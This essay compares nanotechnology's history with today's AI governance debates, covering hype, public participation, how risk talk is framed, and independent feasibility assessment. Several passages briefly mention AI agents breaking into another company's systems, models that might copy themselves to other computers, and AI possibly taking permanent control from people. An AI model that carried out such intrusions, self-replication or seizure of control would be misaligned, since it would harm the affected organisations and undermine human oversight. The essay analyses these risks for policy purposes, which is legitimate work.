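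Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a company's warnings raise or lower trust in that company, though it would not be hard to run one. Researchers could show some people the same warning from an AI company, a university scientist or a government agency, show others a reassurance from the same source, and then ask whom they would trust to decide how fast to proceed. Telling another group that the company had delayed a product because of the danger would test whether the public also takes a warning more seriously when the speaker has given something up because of the danger.

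## Which parallels between nanotechnology and AI hold

Writers have drawn lessons for AI from nanotechnology since at least 2017, and their advice conflicts. Those who admire how the field behaved mostly have its work on nanoparticles in mind, while those who see a warning are thinking mostly of the dispute over molecular manufacturing.

### What earlier comparisons recommend

In October 2023, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley presented nanotechnology as a good example for AI in a Nature Nanotechnology commentary, which they summarized in The Conversation. They credit the NNI with bringing activists, educators and policymakers together with scientists, and point out that the 2003 law committed the program to keep doing so. AI development seemed to them "much more exclusionary", because the White House was giving priority to the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings favored technical experts.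 They want developers to involve outsiders early and often, since people who cannot follow the technical details can often understand the implications.

The advice is sensible, but it rests on too favorable an account of nanotechnology's history. The 2003 law also left out the study of molecular manufacturing, and no futurists attended that December's workshop on social implications. Participation was fairly broad on nanoparticles but narrow on molecular manufacturing, which the field found embarrassing. AI developers who copied this approach could hold many public meetings and still avoid the questions they least wanted to discuss. Maynard and Dudley also had ties to the work they praise, since Maynard had helped lead it and one of the two sat on the board of visitors of a federally funded university center.

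*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) draws on the same period to warn against a split between researchers who study AI's present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who study what much more capable systems might do later. In Stix and Maas's account, nanotechnology researchers hurt themselves by quarreling in public, and the exchange between Drexler and Smalley left a lasting caricature of the field. Policymakers who watch such a quarrel may start to treat both sides as interest groups. Stix and Maas contrast this with the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, and with the scientists whose campaign against missile defenses led up to a 1972 arms control treaty.

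Their remedy is an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on a practical step that leaves deeper disagreements unresolved. It suits disputes that nobody can settle before something has to be done. Such an agreement was available in 2003, because Christine Peterson and Vicki Colvin disagreed about molecular manufacturing but both asked Congress for more research on nanoparticles. Peterson also wanted a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, so the agreement would not have ended the quarrel. Setting that question aside would have suited the people who did not want it examined. The remedy works better for disputes about priorities than for disputes about facts that a study could help settle.

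The Asilomar example is also less clear than Stix and Maas suggest. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the biologists' meeting was a small part of a much longer process. In June 1976, on the evening the National Institutes of Health announced rules based on the meeting, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held his own hearing. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, questioned scientists from Harvard and MIT, and called for regular laboratory inspections, which the federal rules did not require. The city adopted its own ordinance in February 1977 and later became a center of the biotechnology industry. This history supports Maynard and Dudley's advice better than it supports the case for a united front of experts.

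In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons for people who warn about AI. He compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Advocates of both wrote for a popular audience before they had done much technical work. Drexler, for example, published his popular book six years before his textbook. Advocates also disparaged the scientists in neighboring fields, who responded by shutting them out. By one cryonicist's account, biologists who study freezing changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. But Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this mattered much, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

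Two other comparisons warn against treating a technology as a single thing. In a 2017 article on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the World Economic Forum quoted a Greenpeace campaigner who wished he had worried less about the "ology" and more about which hazards were real. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. Klaessig, who compared nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI in 2021, found that nanotechnology's promise of "unique phenomena" had made it harder to regulate, whereas biotechnologists and their regulators had at least studied the same subjects. The campaigner's advice is harder to follow for AI, because one general model can write e-mails, find security flaws and help with biology, so regulators cannot assess its uses entirely separately.

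The newest comparison seems to be an undated essay, *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, by a writer who majored in nanotechnology in the early 2010s. It argues that the field survived because its useful science never depended on Drexler's vision, or even on the word "nano". Television makers sell quantum dots, tiny crystals whose color depends on their size, under brand names that don't mention nanotechnology. Billions of people have received vaccines that rely on lipid nanoparticles, mostly without hearing the term. According to the essay, AI companies probably couldn't drop their vision so easily. The chatbots that made the vision seem real are also the product, and the field's name has included a claim to intelligence since the Dartmouth conference of 1956.

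*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and does not mention nanotechnology. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow their rules, and he found that none was a perfect match. Nanotechnology has few rules of its own to borrow and is more useful as an example of how people in a field talk about its dangers.

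### The vision that raises money and then causes trouble

Drexler's vision helped make nanotechnology exciting enough to fund, and the field's leaders disowned it once it became a liability. The first half of this pattern clearly applies to AI. Investors are paying partly for the promise of machines that can do almost any intellectual work, and researchers contribute to such promises. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) treats the research community as a key source of AI hype and warns that exaggerated claims can narrow the directions of research and lead to bad policy. Nanotechnology's scientists promoted their field in much the same way when they sought NNI funding.

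Leading AI developers have not disowned their most ambitious vision, as nanotechnology's leaders did. They still say they are building extremely powerful general AI, even though Mark Zuckerberg has complained about talk of doom and Britain and the United States have taken the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. Nanotechnology's leaders were rejecting an outsider's idea and had plenty of other work to show Congress, whereas an AI developer would have to reject its own stated purpose.

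The essay on nanotechnology probably exaggerates how hard it would be for AI companies to give up their vision of superintelligence. Their commercials already leave it out, though investors still judge a company partly by what they expect its future models to do. The parallel therefore holds in part, and would hold fully if developers called superintelligence science fiction while still raising money for AI, as Roco and Smalley did with assemblers and nanotechnology.

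### Near hazards and distant ones

Officials slowly studied nanoparticles and stopped studying the larger dangers of molecular manufacturing. The usual complaint about AI is the reverse, that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already harming.

There is little evidence that attention to catastrophic AI risks displaces attention to present harms, or the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among ordinary readers, though *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open the effect on funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill could burden companies and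 hinder innovation, so attention to present harms was not the reason for the veto. One state is a small sample. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that media coverage emphasized short-term risks more from 2022 onward, although fears of extinction were getting a great deal of attention by then.

This parallel fails, mainly because some of AI's distant dangers have come much closer. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that after 60 years nobody had observed recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It recommended prioritizing job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. Within a year, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Nobody working on nanotechnology ever faced a comparable event. Full recursive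 self-improvement had still not arrived, but an official who wanted to address only demonstrated hazards would now have to include some that recently seemed speculative.

A narrower parallel is that the definition of a field's name can affect what gets funded. People often define "AI safety" to cover only or mainly catastrophic harm, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) traces this usage to the origin of the phrase. A broader definition would bring in people who work on bias and everyday accidents. It could also let an institution spend a safety budget without studying catastrophe, much as the size-based definition allowed the NNI to spend billions on nanotechnology and almost nothing on Drexler's version of it.

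### Whether those who warn are pushed aside

Drexler lost his standing in a field whose name he had made famous. In 2000, one biophysicist called Drexler's camp a "lunatic fringe". Nobody could plausibly say the same of the people who have expressed fear of AI, because they include the heads of leading developers and two of the field's most cited scientists. Amodei can build a model or publish an essay without the kind of journals and university posts that nanotechnologists controlled.

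Employees are in a weaker position. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026. The company denies that it fired them because of their concerns, but the researchers say the firings have frightened their former colleagues. Calling someone a "doomer" also lets people dismiss a warning without discussing it, much as calling the warning "science fiction" did in 2003. So the parallel holds in part. The danger is a mainstream subject, but raising it may still be risky for someone who does not run a company.

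People on the margins of a field can also gain authority in it. Muehlhauser describes how American doctors lost control of medical ethics after their profession neglected it for decades. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. Theologians and philosophers had begun to study it full time, and government commissions and courts turned to these newcomers when they needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course. Nanotechnology's leaders could ignore the larger questions without losing authority because no one ever built an assembler that would have made those questions urgent, but AI developers can't count on the larger questions about AI staying hypothetical.

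### Many uncertainties, two sides

Kaplan and Radin showed how magazines turned a long list of doubts about molecular manufacturing into a contest between Drexler and Smalley. Discussions of AI often similarly reduce complex disagreements to a single number, "P(doom)", which is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

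Each of these numbers combines a person's views on how capable AI will become and how soon, whether developers will be able to control it, and, if they lose control, how much damage it could do before someone stopped it. Two people might both answer "10 percent" and disagree about all of these. Stix and Maas cite a proposal to compare views separately on the systems' capabilities, their impacts, and how certain and how extreme those impacts are. That would be a much better basis for debate than a single number from each person.

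The survey also found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people who have not read the arguments they reject. Drexler's critics, too, had mostly not examined his technical work. But causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

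This parallel holds and is the closest of the five. Even the Swedish study sorted articles by whether they emphasized short-term or long-term risk, though a story about AI-assisted hacking could easily belong in both groups. The harm may be smaller than it was for nanotechnology, because people can check many claims about AI against working systems and because the 2026 argument over slowing down had more than two sides. Some critics called Anthropic's warnings too weak, and others called them self-serving.

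### Fear of the public

Nanotechnology's leaders prepared for a public revolt, though polls showed little sign of one. With AI, public worry is already evident. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters thought the large-scale risks of advanced AI were more likely and more serious than experts did. Voters also wanted slower development, though both groups agreed that international bodies should govern the risks. By 2018 Nerlich had already noticed people using the phrase "Franken-algorithm", an echo of the "Frankenfood" that had worried nanotechnologists.

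The parallel fails because the public concern that nanotechnologists feared does exist for AI. People may still use AI despite their concern, just as Americans who worried about genetically modified food did not refuse it.

AI's leaders may be repeating a related mistake, however. Nanotechnologists tried to calm fears of gray goo when people were more worried about jobs and privacy. An AI executive who answers complaints about data centers with a more cheerful essay about superintelligence would be making much the same mistake.

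### How much the differences matter

The most important difference is that AI exists. Nobody in 2003 could test what a molecular factory would do, because nobody could build one. Researchers can give an AI model a task, watch it misbehave and change the conditions to find out why.

This weakens one of the better arguments for ignoring remote dangers. One of Nordmann's 2007 examples of "if and then" reasoning was the argument that if machines come to act more independently, then criminal law has to hold them responsible. By 2026 the condition was much closer to being met, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but the conclusion still does not follow, because legislators could hold the company responsible instead.

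Nordmann also distrusted graphs that extrapolate the past pace of technical progress, and that criticism still applies. Anthropic's measurements of its own models are far better evidence than a curve meant to describe all technology, but nobody can be sure that the trend they show will continue.

The two fields also differ in who funds them. Congress paid for the NNI, so it could order a study of the program, and historians can ask to see the records. An AI company owns most of the evidence about its models and can decide who sees it. According to the nanotechnology essay, public money gave scientists decades to produce something useful, whereas private investors may leave suddenly if they stop believing in the vision. AI developers therefore have a reason to keep promoting the vision even when they doubt it.

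AI may be easier to inspect than nanotechnology in one respect. The largest models currently need huge data centers, whereas inspectors might have found little evidence of a molecular factory. Vermeer argues that governments can control physical assets much more easily than knowledge, and that AI could suit rules like those for nuclear technology if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor.

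It also matters that company chiefs are giving the warnings. Smalley and Roco had an interest in playing down the danger, so a cautious listener in 2003 could have assumed that it was somewhat greater than they said. With Amodei, a listener cannot tell in advance which way to adjust, because he has reasons to exaggerate the danger but his company's August risk report understated it.

### Separating what is possible from what is frightening

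Smalley ended a technical argument about chemistry by accusing Drexler of scaring children. The accusation had no bearing on whether a tool can place a carbon atom, but it gave readers who wanted to protect children a reason to hope that the chemistry would fail. People who write about AI could avoid this by reporting what a system did, how often and under what conditions before discussing what might follow.

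Amodei's September 2026 essay described a real break-in, forecast much worse attacks within a year and proposed a plan that his critics think would benefit Anthropic. Readers who distrust the plan can easily dismiss the break-in along with it, which would be harder if they appeared in separate documents.

Drexler's experience is the best reason to doubt that this would work. In 2004 he complained that talk of gray goo had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition, but when he and Phoenix tried to separate the two questions that year, headline writers dropped the distinction. Separating the questions could also make a real emergency sound routine. Writers can reduce both problems by answering both questions in the first sentence, since many people will read no further, but they cannot stop others from quoting only half of that sentence.

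### Having outsiders judge feasibility

In 2003, the House wanted independent experts to assess molecular manufacturing, and the review that eventually considered it was more accurate than either Smalley or Foresight. For AI, the equivalent would be regular outside assessments of specific claims, such as that a model can copy itself to other computers or carry out a large cyberattack without help. An article in Issues in Science and Technology concludes from its historical cases that self-policing by experts is never enough.

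One of those cases shows why assessors also need someone who will act on their findings. Police in Berkeley, California, began using the polygraph, or lie detector, in 1921. Judges kept it mostly out of court because scientists did not accept it, and a 2003 review by the National Academies helped keep it out. Employers were free to ignore the scientists, and by 1983 those outside the federal government were giving job applicants and staff more than a million polygraph tests a year, although the scientific evidence for the tests was limited. An AI assessment may have as little effect if the company can ignore it.

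Speed is a serious difficulty. The National Research Council took more than two years after the law passed to publish its review, and AI developers could release several generations of models in that time. Outsiders can work faster. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published a week later, but it depended on the company's permission and had to accept heavy redactions. A law could guarantee access, but there might still be too few qualified people with no ties to the industry.

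Publishing the answer can also be dangerous, because confirmation that a weapon is feasible may encourage others to build it. Secrecy does not reliably prevent this. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists took the papers' disappearance as confirmation that fission could produce a weapon, and pressed their government harder to build one. Assessors could publish their conclusions and withhold the methods, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses they found in cryptography, but rivals would still learn that the weapon was feasible.

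### Funding research before experts agree

Scientists' doubts about assemblers became a reason not to study them. A funder can avoid this mistake by starting with a small investigation. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) briefly examined a technology whose feasibility was still in dispute, to help the organization decide whether to look further. Larger programs need not cost much either. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and that this spending probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

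This argument still applies to the disputed dangers of AI, including the possibility that AI could permanently take control from people. Experts who put that probability near zero and experts who put it near 100% should both want better evidence, if only to show that the other side is wrong. The argument is no longer needed for dangers that researchers can already observe, such as agents that break into other systems.

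Nordmann and Rip also objected that scholars who discuss the ethics of a powerful future technology make its arrival seem more likely. The two argued that this is why nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were the first to ask for such discussions. An AI company could benefit in the same way from a well-funded institute that studies how people can survive the company's products, particularly if the company pays for it.

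This is a good reason to be careful about who pays for research and what they pay for, but not to avoid studying disputed dangers. Nordmann and Rip themselves wanted more scrutiny of the "quality of promises", and asked the media, university press offices and scientists to represent new technologies responsibly. Funders could address much of their objection by supporting research that might show a danger to be smaller than the companies claim, and by ending a program if its research showed this.
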